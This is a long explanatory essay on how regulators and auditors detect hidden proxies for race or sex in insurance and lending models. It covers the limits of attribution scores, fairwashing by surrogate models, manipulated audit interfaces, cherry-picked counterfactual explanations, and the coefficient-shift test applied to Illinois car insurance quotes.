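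Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

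The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose premiums can depend only on mileage, and a customer drives 12,000 miles a year. Completeness means her score for mileage must equal her premium minus the average premium. If one insurer charges everybody $400, her score is zero, and mileage has no effect. A second insurer charges $380 below 11,000 miles and $420 above 13,000, with a steady rise in between, so she pays $400. If its customers' mileages are evenly balanced around 12,000, the average premium is also $400 and her score is again zero, even though driving another thousand miles would raise her premium by $20.

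The second insurer could also give her any attribution score by changing only what it charges people who drive more than 30,000 miles. That would change the average premium but not prices near 12,000 miles. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the customer's value and any score, some model has both.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take a range of values around the customer's own, and the comparison data includes some values outside the neighbourhood the auditor cares about. Second, the family of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. This second condition holds for neural networks of moderate size but not for weighted sums.

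Suppose now that an auditor wants to use the scores to tell models that ignore a feature from models that respond to it. Specificity is the probability of clearing a model that ignores the feature, and sensitivity is the probability of flagging one that responds, each taken for the model on which the auditor's rule does worst. For any rule that uses only the scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

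Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1, so in this worst case the scores are no better than a coin.

A worst case might never come up in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. For individual cases, they checked whether the scores could identify which features a network was sensitive to and which way each one pushed the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data but not on images, perhaps because the networks trained on tables were fairly simple.

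A score near zero doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival results. An auditor could make the same mistake and clear a suspected proxy. A safer test sets the feature to many different values and checks whether the output changes. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs give at least a 90% chance of detecting a real response, with no false alarms, as long as the output can't change too abruptly. An auditor can run a pricing model that many times quickly.

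None of this explains the failure in Model 2, which is a weighted sum of yes-or-no features. Its attribution scores accurately reflect its weights, and an intervention test on any one of the 25 features would show only that the feature adds $4.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Attribution can also miss a proxy when two features carry nearly the same information, because the trained model may rely on either one. Suppose the data for Model 1 also contain Z′, a near-copy of Z. One training run may put the $25 charge on Z and the next may put it on Z′. An auditor who knows that Z is a proxy but does not know about Z′ would catch the first model and pass the second, although customers would pay almost the same prices under both.

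Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of correlated features, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. A faithful ranking places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" for a different property.)

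To prove this, suppose the features are income and debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for every model. But some model gives debt-to-income ratio the higher score, and a faithful ranking would have to put that feature first for that model. So a ranking can't be complete, stable and faithful at once.

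The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property and argue that it is common. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method treats them alike, swapping their roles turns a good model into an equally good one with the attribution scores reversed. By symmetry, each feature should rank first in half of all training runs. They conclude that a fairness audit's verdict is "a coin flip" when it depends on whether a proxy ranks above some innocent feature.

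To measure how often rankings change in practice, they also trained 20 gradient-boosted models (sums of many small decision trees) on each of 77 public datasets, varying only the random seed. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features came out in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. This happened in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

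A dataset counted if it had even one unstable pair, and a large dataset may have hundreds of correlated pairs. The survey therefore shows that unstable pairs are common, but not that most of any ranking is unreliable. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models will often fail to reveal a slightly unstable pair. However, they put the survey's chance of detecting such a pair at 32% in some places and about 60% in others.

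The "coin flip" requires two features that are correlated and matter about equally. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in 32,581 loan records from Lending Club. Borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much, so it always ranked higher. In artificial credit data, where income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99, the order changed only 8% of the time. The theorem's even odds apply to perfectly matched features, and real features may be much less closely matched.

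The result also concerns retraining. A model already in use has one set of weights, so two auditors who examine it with the same method and data will get the same ranking, as Caraker and colleagues say. A regulator can therefore get a repeatable ranking for an insurer's current model, but the insurer may replace a model that passes this year with an almost identical one that fails.

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains the model many times with different seeds, averages each feature's scores across the versions, and reports a tie when two averages are too close to separate. The company can keep using its original model. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. Some pairs of features need more models. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei still changed places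 29.8% of the time with 25 models and became stable only with 50. They add that switching to conditional scores would not solve the problem for features with equal causal effects.

Averaging would give Z and Z′ scores of about $6.25 each, so the auditor who knew only about Z would notice it whichever version the company had chosen. The averages describe what the training process tends to produce, which may be what an auditor wants when applying the substitution criterion, since it is also about training. For Model 2, averaging makes no difference if the retrained versions are similar, because each of the 25 features still scores about $2.

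### Looking for a proxy that nobody has named

Only an auditor who already knows about Z can easily catch Model 1. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how much that knowledge matters. The experiments used image-recognition networks that are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but few studies have examined the question as directly.

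A spurious signal is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Adebayo and colleagues planted three such signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared only in images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty, although a hospital's tag has no bearing on a patient's age.

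They then checked that the networks had learned the signal by adding it to images from other classes. They counted a network as reliant on the signal if more than 85% of its answers switched to the marked class. In the normal networks they used for comparison, the figure was below 10% for every signal. For images, attribution methods produce a heatmap that shows how much each part of the picture contributed to the answer.

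When the researchers knew what to look for and had images containing it, the heatmaps could reveal a visible signal such as the tag, but they were less effective for the blurred background. The harder test used only ordinary images without the signal, as an auditor who had never heard of the tag might. In that test, the heatmaps of networks that relied on the signal were too similar to those of normal networks to give a dependable warning. The heatmaps also sometimes raised false alarms by highlighting a signal that the network did not use.

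Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. None of the three kinds of explanation tested helped unwarned participants spot the faulty models. The only method that helped those who had been warned tests a network for a concept the user has named, and it worked only for visible signals.

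Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the heatmaps may contain useful information that people cannot see. For each of three signals, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 normal ones on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a program to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. Working from heatmaps, the program was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for random noise, compared with 50% for guessing.

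This is good evidence that the failures in the earlier study came partly from the people reading the heatmaps. But the program was trained on explanations from 70 networks with exactly the same fault, so somebody had to know about the signal beforehand. An insurance auditor could do something similar with Model 2. The sign of each score shows whether a customer has that feature, so a program could predict A correctly from a customer's 25 scores about 85% of the time, but it would first need training on customers whose A was known.

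### Putting the scores back together

Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that it correctly measures what it is meant to measure. Each of the 25 features in Model 2 adds $4 to the price, and a score of $2 accurately summarizes that effect.

Interventional scores can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model on Lending Club data to predict whether borrowers would default, then simulated applicants resetting up to ten features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Predicted risk fell much more when the features were ranked by interventional scores than by conditional ones. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs accurate information about each feature and has little use for a finding about the whole protected group.

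Since the scores are in dollars and add up, an auditor can also combine them. If the auditor adds each customer's 25 scores in Model 2 and then averages the sizes of these totals across customers, the set scores about $11.70, more than the ordinary rating factor's $10. Theory supports scoring features in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups.

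The auditor still has to decide which features belong together. Auditors often group features that correlate with each other, and Caraker and colleagues' survey looked at pairs with a correlation above 0.5. In Model 2, the correlation between any two of the 25 features is only 0.04, because they are linked only through A, so a search for correlated pairs would miss them. Grouping features by subject might work, for example by adding up everything the insurer knows about customers' shopping, but only if the proxies happen to fall under one subject.

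An auditor who knows A for a sample of customers can calculate how much each feature contributes to the price gap between members and non-members. For each feature, they subtract the average signed score among non-members from the average among members. In Model 2, the difference is 80 cents for each of the 25 features and zero for the ordinary factor, which adds up to the $20 price gap. The differences add up to the gap in any model, because a complete method accounts for the whole of every customer's price. The resulting list includes every feature responsible, even those too small to notice on their own. The auditor still has to compare the $20 with the difference in what the two groups cost the insurer in claims, since the list would be the same whether or not those costs differed.

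## Surrogate models, and explanations chosen by the party being audited

An auditor with full access to a pricing model can still miss a proxy, and most auditors have far less access. Companies often treat their models as trade secrets. If customers complain, a company may hand over a surrogate instead of the model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree that reproduces most of the model's decisions. The auditor then has to judge the model from a surrogate that the company chose.

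### How a good copy can hide the whole gap

To fit a surrogate, an analyst takes records of real or invented people, runs the original model on each one, and trains a simple model to predict its outputs. The analyst tries to maximize fidelity, the share of people for whom the two models agree. Analysts do much the same when they fit a regression to insurers' quotes or build a replacement model for a language model, though they measure error differently.

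Fidelity counts everybody equally, so mistakes about a small group hardly lower it. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and 20% of them belong to a minority. The bank's model approves 60% of the majority and 35% of the minority. A surrogate makes the same decisions as the model, except that it approves 50 minority applicants whom the model rejects, which raises the minority's approval rate to 60%.

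| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Model's approvals | 480 (60%) | 70 (35%) | 550 |
| Surrogate's approvals | 480 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 600 |
| Decisions on which they agree | 800 | 150 | 950 |
| Fidelity | 100% | 75% | 95% |

The surrogate has 95% fidelity, but anyone who reads it will conclude that the bank approves both groups at the same rate. Calculating fidelity separately for each group reveals the problem, because the surrogate agrees with the model on 100% of majority applicants but only 75% of minority applicants.

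The smaller the group, the fewer errors it takes to hide a gap. If the group makes up a share p of applicants and the gap in approval rates is g, the surrogate needs to be wrong about only p × g of all applicants. Here that is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the minority were 5% of applicants, a surrogate could hide the same gap with almost 99% fidelity.

A surrogate like this could also arise without any intent to mislead. A small decision tree has room for only a few questions, and training tends to select the ones that correct the most errors. A question that matters only for 50 minority applicants can raise fidelity by at most five percentage points, so training may instead select one that affects more people.

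### Many surrogates fit equally well

A surrogate with 95% fidelity can show different gaps depending on which 50 people it gets wrong. If it wrongly approves 50 minority applicants, it shows no gap. If it wrongly rejects 50 minority applicants, it approves only 10% of them and shows a gap of 50 points, twice the true gap. If it wrongly approves 25 majority applicants and wrongly rejects another 25, it shows the true gap of 25 points.

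Researchers call a collection of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Formally, it contains every model f of a given type for which

L(f) ≤ (1 + τ) × L(f*)

L is the model's error, f* is the best model of that type, and τ is the tolerance. If the best surrogate differs from the bank's model on 4% of applicants and τ is 0.25, the set contains every surrogate that differs on 5% or fewer.

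Such sets can be large because features correlate, so rules based on different features may sort most people the same way. But not every pattern of 50 errors corresponds to a simple rule, so in practice the choice is probably narrower than the full range from 0 to 50 points, by an amount that depends on the data.

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the term for creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. They imagined a company that has to explain its decisions to a group of people who have complained. Using American census records, they trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000, then searched for lists of rules that agreed with the model but showed a smaller gap between men and women. The model's gap was 13 points, while the best list of rules had a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases.

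They also ran an attribution tool on both models. Gender ranked second among the original model's features but last among the surrogate's. An auditor who applied feature attribution to the surrogate would therefore have been falsely reassured.

When the task was to predict reoffending from Florida criminal records, the best surrogate reduced the racial gap from 17 points to 8. But its fidelity was only 74.8%, so it disagreed with the original model about one person in four, which might make an auditor suspicious.

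A company has even more freedom when it explains one person's result, because the surrogate has to match only one decision. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women in the census data who had received unfavourable predictions. For each one, they found a list of rules that gave the same prediction and showed no gender gap among similar people.

A later study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), measured this freedom more systematically. It added data on a Portuguese bank's marketing calls and on Taiwanese credit card users, and used several kinds of model and four definitions of fairness. Surrogates that showed at most half of the model's unfairness still had fidelities above 92% on the census data, 96% on the marketing data, 90% on the credit card data and 81% on the Florida data. Surrogates fitted without any attempt to hide unfairness had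 similar fidelities. The credit card result is less striking because the gap between men and women in those models' predictions was only two or three points, which a surrogate can halve with very few errors.

Surrogates that made a model look fairer than it was did not reliably fail on new people or after the company updated its model. One surrogate built to imitate a neural network on the census data had a fidelity of 95%, and it agreed with three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone cannot reveal fairwashing.

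They suggest calculating the range of gaps across all the high-fidelity surrogates. This range was wider for the census data than for the Florida data. If every high-fidelity surrogate shows roughly the same gap as the model, the company has little to choose from, and the auditor can put more trust in whichever one the company offers.

### Testing fidelity group by group

Low fidelity within a group is a useful clue, but some understatement of the gap is normal even in an honest surrogate. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, prove this with a short calculation. Let b be the model's approval rate in one group. Suppose the surrogate approves a share T of the people whom the model approves, and a share F of those whom the model rejects. Its approval rate in that group is then

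T × b + F × (1 − b) = F + (T − F) × b

If T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × model's gap

T − F equals 1 only if the surrogate never makes a mistake. Any imperfect surrogate whose errors are equally common in both groups therefore understates the gap. If T is 95% and F is 5%, the bank's 25-point gap appears as 22.5 points in the surrogate.

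Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing unless the model is fair. Their theorem excludes surrogates that exaggerate the gap because a company would have no reason to offer one, although such surrogates can occur when error rates differ between groups. A surrogate that shows a smaller gap than the real one therefore does not prove to an auditor that the company was dishonest.

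Stronger evidence comes from differences in T and F between the groups. In the bank example, T is 100% for both groups, but F is 0% for the majority and 38% for the minority (50 of the 130 people the model rejects).

An auditor should compare these two rates as well as the fidelities. A different surrogate might wrongly reject 100 majority applicants and wrongly approve 25 minority applicants. It would then approve 47.5% of each group, so the gap would disappear. Its fidelity would be 87.5% in both groups, so comparing fidelities would reveal nothing. But T would be 79% for the majority and 100% for the minority, while F would be zero for the majority and 19% for the minority.

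Shamsabadi and colleagues turned this idea into a test called FRAUD-Detect. It combines the differences in error rates into one number using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the number exceeds a chosen threshold, the test flags the surrogate. The auditor must be able to run the surrogate and needs data on the people who complained, the decisions they received, and their group membership, but the company does not have to provide its model.

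In tests on three datasets, with four kinds of model and two kinds of surrogate, the divergence rose as the surrogates hid more. In one case from the Florida data, halving the gap that the surrogate showed quadrupled the divergence.

A company that knows about the test could try to stay below the threshold. For one Florida model with a gap of 21.4 points, a threshold of 0.2 still allowed a high-fidelity surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the company could achieve was 10.7 points. The test therefore limits this deception but doesn't prevent it, since the company could still hide half the gap. An even lower threshold would leave less room for deception but might flag honest surrogates, whose errors also differ somewhat between groups.

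Anyone who knows the decision on each applicant and the applicant's group can find the gap without this test, by comparing 60% with 35%. The test adds evidence about whether to believe the company's explanation, which matters if the company relies on that explanation in its defence.

It also cannot detect when a surrogate gives false reasons, such as income when the model it copies relies on zip code, if the surrogate's errors are equally rare in both groups. Aïvodji and colleagues cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani showing that high-fidelity surrogates can use innocuous features very different from the model's own. Such a surrogate could reproduce the gap accurately and still hide the proxy that causes it.

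### Checking answers against a second source

These comparisons assume that the auditor has the company's real decisions. People who complain can supply the decisions they received, but an auditor who queries the company directly has to trust the answers.

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues study online platforms that answer auditors through a special interface to meet their obligations under European law. A platform could run one model for its users and give auditors the answers of a fairer one. An auditor with no other source cannot tell those answers from the answers of a platform that really is fair, no matter how many questions they ask.

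They simulated this with census data. The platform's real model gave favourable predictions to women only 24% as often as to men, far below the 80% that American employment guidelines use as a rule of thumb. On the audit interface, the platform changed some of the women's unfavourable predictions to favourable ones. If it changed fewer than 32% of them, it still failed the 80% test, and the auditor knew something was wrong. If it changed 32% or more, it passed, and an auditor with a single source could not detect the manipulation.

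The remedy is to compare the audit interface with a source that the platform does not control or cannot easily tailor to the auditor, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources do not have to match perfectly. In the simulation, the audit interface had a field for gender but the second source had only first names, so the auditor guessed gender from the last letter of each name and was right 94.2% of the time. At that error rate, an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, so a much higher number would suggest manipulation.

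The audit used 127 of its 750 queries for such comparisons, which gave it a 70% chance of catching a platform that manipulated 32% of the answers. More comparisons would raise that chance but leave fewer queries for measuring the gap.

The auditor must estimate the accuracy of the guesses independently, for example from census data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the comparison becomes useless if the platform can influence that estimate, because it can then pass off altered answers as wrong guesses. The comparison also fails if the platform can tell the auditor apart from its ordinary users.

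During the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between the data TikTok provided through its official interface and what its users saw. Such discrepancies can have innocent causes, but nobody would have noticed them by looking at the official interface alone.

Auditors can also use their own expectations as a check. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), by some of the same researchers, argues that detecting manipulation requires some knowledge of which answers are likely. It represents this knowledge as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to find, given the task. The auditor may need to keep those expectations private, since a company that knows them can adjust its answers to fit.

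A company can also answer truthfully during the audit and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much freedom this leaves if the company must keep its decisions the same only for the people the auditor checked. Let B be the number of people checked, and s the size of the larger group. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, namely those it rejects in the favoured group and those it approves in the other group. A company determined to widen the gap can then do so by at least

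(N − B) / s

Suppose the bank shows the auditor a model that approves 60% of each group. It rejects 320 majority applicants and approves 120 minority applicants, so N is 440. If the auditor checks 100 people, the bank can later create a gap of at least (440 − 100) / 800, or 42.5 points, without contradicting any answer it gave. The auditor would have to check 440 of the 1,000 applicants to reduce this lower limit to zero.

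This is a worst case, because it assumes that the company can reverse any unchecked decision. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary models, the gap grew by less than the formula allows. The calculation also assumes that the auditor never returns. Regular checks on the decisions that customers receive would make the switch much riskier for the company.

### Scoring explanations

Aïvodji and colleagues review work by Slack and co-authors, among others, showing that companies can also falsify attribution scores and the data samples they give to auditors. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to recognise false scores. Its measure, AXE, assumes that a good explanation names the features that best predict the model's output.

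For each person, AXE finds the most similar people in the real data, comparing them only on the features that the explanation ranks highest. It then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict the model's output for that person. The explanation's score is the share of predictions that are correct.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten lending and criminal justice models that relied on race or gender but misled SHAP or LIME about it. AXE always gave the true explanation a higher score than the false ones. For one lending model, the scores were 1.00 and 0.68. Two older measures, which alter features and record how much the output changes, failed in half the tests.

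The perfect result came from a fairly easy task. The models received race or gender as an input, and the features named in the false explanations predicted the models' decisions much less well than race or gender did. A close proxy would be harder to expose. If an insurer's data contain two nearly identical features and its model uses only one, an explanation that names the other would probably score almost as well, because AXE scores explanations by how well the named features predict the model's output. AXE also cannot test an explanation that names race if the data have no race column.

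### Explanations that are true but selective

A company can also mislead people without telling them anything false. A lender that rejects an applicant can give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who is truthfully told that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years, but not that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

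Under their definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the criterion the company really set out to use. If the lender prefers explanations that change the fewest features, it should have given her the one about gender, which changes one feature, while the other changes two.

They then asked whether an auditor could detect this. Using census data, they generated ten explanations for each person and avoided those that involved sex, marital status or relationship status. The auditor had the company's code and knew its stated criterion for choosing explanations. If the company claimed to choose the smallest overall change, the auditor could see that explanations with smaller changes existed. If it claimed to change the fewest features, none of the first ten cases exposed the selection, and only eight of the first 100 did.

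Eight clear cases might be enough for an auditor who checked that many. But the company can look at all the explanations first, then announce whichever reasonable criterion favours the ones it wants to give.

Detection is harder if the auditor has only part of the procedure, because the explanations also vary by chance. Hinns and colleagues ran 100 pairs of tests. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by that measure even though it had withheld explanations. If the auditor has only the explanations, detection is infeasible under almost any realistic conditions.

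Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than trying to detect selection afterwards. A regulator could, for example, make a company commit to its method, ranking criterion and random settings before it generates any explanations. An auditor who can run the model could more simply change the applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes. This test works only if sex is an input, and a model that uses proxies for sex would pass it.

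### What detection requires

An explanation that a company controls is testimony from an interested party. It may be accurate, and it can help an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor has to check it against evidence the company did not select.

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on what they want to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained programs to audit more than 3,000 small models and varied how much information each program had. In one task, the programs estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and computing power helped much more than access to the model's internals, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

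Another task was to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different one. A program given only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, regardless of how many queries it made or how much computing power it had. Access to the model's numerical scores and internal layers raised the average chance of ranking a false answer as more suspicious than a true one from 50% to about 69%, which is still far from reliable. These models had only five inputs each.

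To measure a gap between groups, an auditor mainly needs many real decisions, gathered independently of the company, and a record of which group each person belongs to. The group labels may be harder to get. Car insurers say they do not collect information about race, so an auditor may have to infer race from names or addresses and allow for mistakes.

The auditor also needs a second source, or access to the model that customers use, to establish that the company's answers are real. Goyal and colleagues found that internal access helps expose false answers, but it offers little protection if the company shows the auditor one model and uses another.

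## Insurance prices: testing for proxies

American insurance regulators have started asking insurers to look for proxies in their own pricing. The tests they have proposed compare prices or approvals between racial groups, so they do not depend on attribution scores or surrogates. If a gap appears, the insurer has to find the feature responsible. Colorado's draft rules would use the coefficient-shift test for this, which checks whether a feature's apparent effect shrinks once race is taken into account.

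### What Colorado and New York require

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169*, enacted in 2021, prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, or models that rely on them, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex or other protected attributes. These data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, occupation and location, supplement insurers' traditional methods. Under the law, discrimination is unfair if the data correlate with a protected attribute and using them leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the protected group that exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. Insurers may therefore be allowed to use data that correlate with race if the resulting price gap matches a gap in claims.

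The law left the testing method to the state's insurance commissioner. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes the draft method that the Colorado Division of Insurance released for life insurance in September 2023. Each insurer would infer applicants' race from their names and addresses, then check whether race predicted approvals or premiums after allowing for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. A statistically significant gap of more than 5 percentage points in approval rates, or 5% of the average premium, would trigger tests of individual features.

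Insurers complained that the draft was too prescriptive. In June 2024, their trade group, the American Council of Life Insurers, proposed an alternative that would also control for the model's own output when measuring the gap. Xin and colleagues note that the test would then cover only disparities that the model's output does not already contain. This would also make the test nearly useless for finding proxies. Suppose a model gives each applicant a risk score and the insurer sets premiums strictly by score. People with the same score pay the same premium, so the test would find no gap even if the model computed the score entirely from proxies for race.

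Colorado has been slow to set testing rules. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) explains that in August 2025 the division extended its rules on how life insurers govern their use of such data to car and health insurers, which have had to show evidence of compliance on request since July 2026. The rules also require insurers to describe their quantitative testing each year, but the division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from doing so in 2024 and 2025 because the division had not yet said what the testing should be. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the division reissued the bulletin in June 2026 and excused all three kinds of insurer until it adopts testing rules. Almost five years after the law passed, insurers had to maintain a process for detecting unfair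 discrimination without being told by the state how to measure it.

New York gives insurers more discretion. A January 2024 proposal would have required them to show that external data did not serve as a proxy for a protected class. Under the final circular letter, issued that July, insurers must instead evaluate how strongly the data correlate with protected classes and, if they find a correlation, consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires the data, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The letter encourages quantitative assessments but prescribes no method, and the regulator does not expect insurers to collect more information about race for these assessments.

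Other states are still writing rules. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported a new proposal in December. *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes the commissioner's plan to ban marital status, which car insurers have been able to use since 1996, rather than test it. Bans often fail because models learn stand-ins for the banned factor during training. California has some protection against this because the commissioner must approve any optional rating factor, but an insurer could still put more weight on the approved factors it already uses.

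### How the coefficient-shift test works

Huang and Hooker take the test from a 2011 paper by Pope and Sydnor, who illustrated it with employment data. It uses two regressions, each of which fits a weighted sum to the same prices. Let P be the price, W the suspected proxy, X the legitimate rating factors and A the protected attribute. The first regression leaves out A:

P = μ + φW + γX + residual

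The second includes it:

P = μ′ + φ′W + κA + γ′X + residual

The coefficient φ is the difference in price associated with W among people who have the same X. If W accounted for part of the association between A and price, adding A to the regression changes W's coefficient to φ′. The test measures the shift, φ − φ′. Huang and Hooker flag W if the shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of φ, a threshold they chose themselves.

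The size of the shift follows from ordinary regression algebra:

φ − φ′ = κ × δ

Here δ is the difference in A associated with W among people with the same X. So a shift occurs only if W is related to A, and A is related to price after allowing for W and X.

An auditor can learn something different by running the same test on claims instead of prices. The insurer from Model 1 charges an extra $25 to customers with feature Z, which matches A for 90% of each group. Suppose it chose $25 because customers with Z cost that much more in claims on average. In one case, Z records hard braking, which accounts for the whole difference. In the other, Z accounts for only $9, but members of the protected group cost $20 more whether or not they have Z, for reasons nobody has measured. Membership is 80 percentage points more common among customers with Z, so it accounts for the remaining 0.8 × $20 = $16.

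| What the regression explains | Coefficient on Z without A | Coefficient on Z with A | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, if Z accounts for the whole difference | $25 | $25 | $0 |
| Claims, if membership accounts for part of it | $25 | $9 | $16 |
| Prices, in both cases | $25 | $25 | $0 |

The regressions on claims distinguish the two cases, but the regression on prices cannot, because the insurer charges $25 for Z and nothing for A in both. κ is therefore zero and there is no shift, even though members pay $20 more on average.

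This is a serious weakness in Colorado's draft, which applies the test to approvals and premiums. If the regression includes every feature that the insurer's model uses, and the model is close to a weighted sum, the test could show a racial gap in its first stage but fail to identify any feature behind it in its second. Applying the test to claims is a better way to find out why a feature is useful. Huang and Hooker note that the Federal Trade Commission applied the same logic to claims costs in 2007, when it investigated whether credit scores were a proxy for race in car insurance.

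A shift can still appear in prices if they depend on something the regression leaves out. W may then be picking up the effect of an omitted feature that also correlates with race. Researchers outside the industry usually face this problem because they have quotes but not the insurer's full list of features. Colorado's law does not help them, since it treats the documents insurers submit as trade secrets.

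### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker tried the test on ProPublica's data, which contain 31,382 quotes from 34 Illinois insurers in 923 zip codes. Every quote is for the same imaginary driver. In the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents are not white, the average premium was 35.5% higher than elsewhere ($482, compared with $356), while average claims costs were only 11.6% higher.

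They first measured each insurer's price gap, adjusting for claims costs in the zip code and whether the zip code was in Chicago. Analysts judge whether such a gap could be due to chance by using its standard error, an estimate of how much the gap would vary from sample to sample. The usual formula assumes that the residuals, the differences between the actual prices and the regression's predictions, are random noise of the same typical size for everyone.

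A pricing algorithm has no such noise, because it returns the same quote every time it receives the same profile. The residuals instead show where a simple weighted sum fails to match the insurer's pricing rule. If it fits worse in minority zip codes than in white ones, for example, the usual formula misjudges the uncertainty about the gap between them. The two formulas are

usual: s² (DᵀD)⁻¹

corrected: (DᵀD)⁻¹ (Σ dᵢdᵢᵀrᵢ²) (DᵀD)⁻¹

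D is the table of features used in the regression, dᵢ is the row for zip code i (written as a column), rᵢ is its residual and s² is the average squared residual. The usual formula applies s² to every row, while the corrected one uses each row's own residual. Huang and Hooker use a version that also enlarges the residuals of unusual rows. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so no single adjustment would have worked for every insurer.

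The correction did not change the main result. Under either formula, all 34 insurers charged significantly more in minority zip codes, with gaps from $34 a year at Garrison to $158 at Metropolitan Property and Casualty.

Huang and Hooker also reverse the burden of proof. An insurer can pass an ordinary significance test because there are too few data to reveal a gap. Their test passes an insurer only if the data show that the gap is within a set tolerance, and if there are too few data to tell, the verdict is "insufficient information". They required the gap to be less than $18.51 (5% of the average premium) and the ratio between prices in the two kinds of zip code to be between 0.8 and 1.25. None of the 34 insurers passed, but 17 were well within the range for the ratio and failed only on the dollar amount, so a regulator who used the ratio alone would have cleared them.

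The coefficient-shift test needed a larger correction. The variance of the difference between two estimates is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

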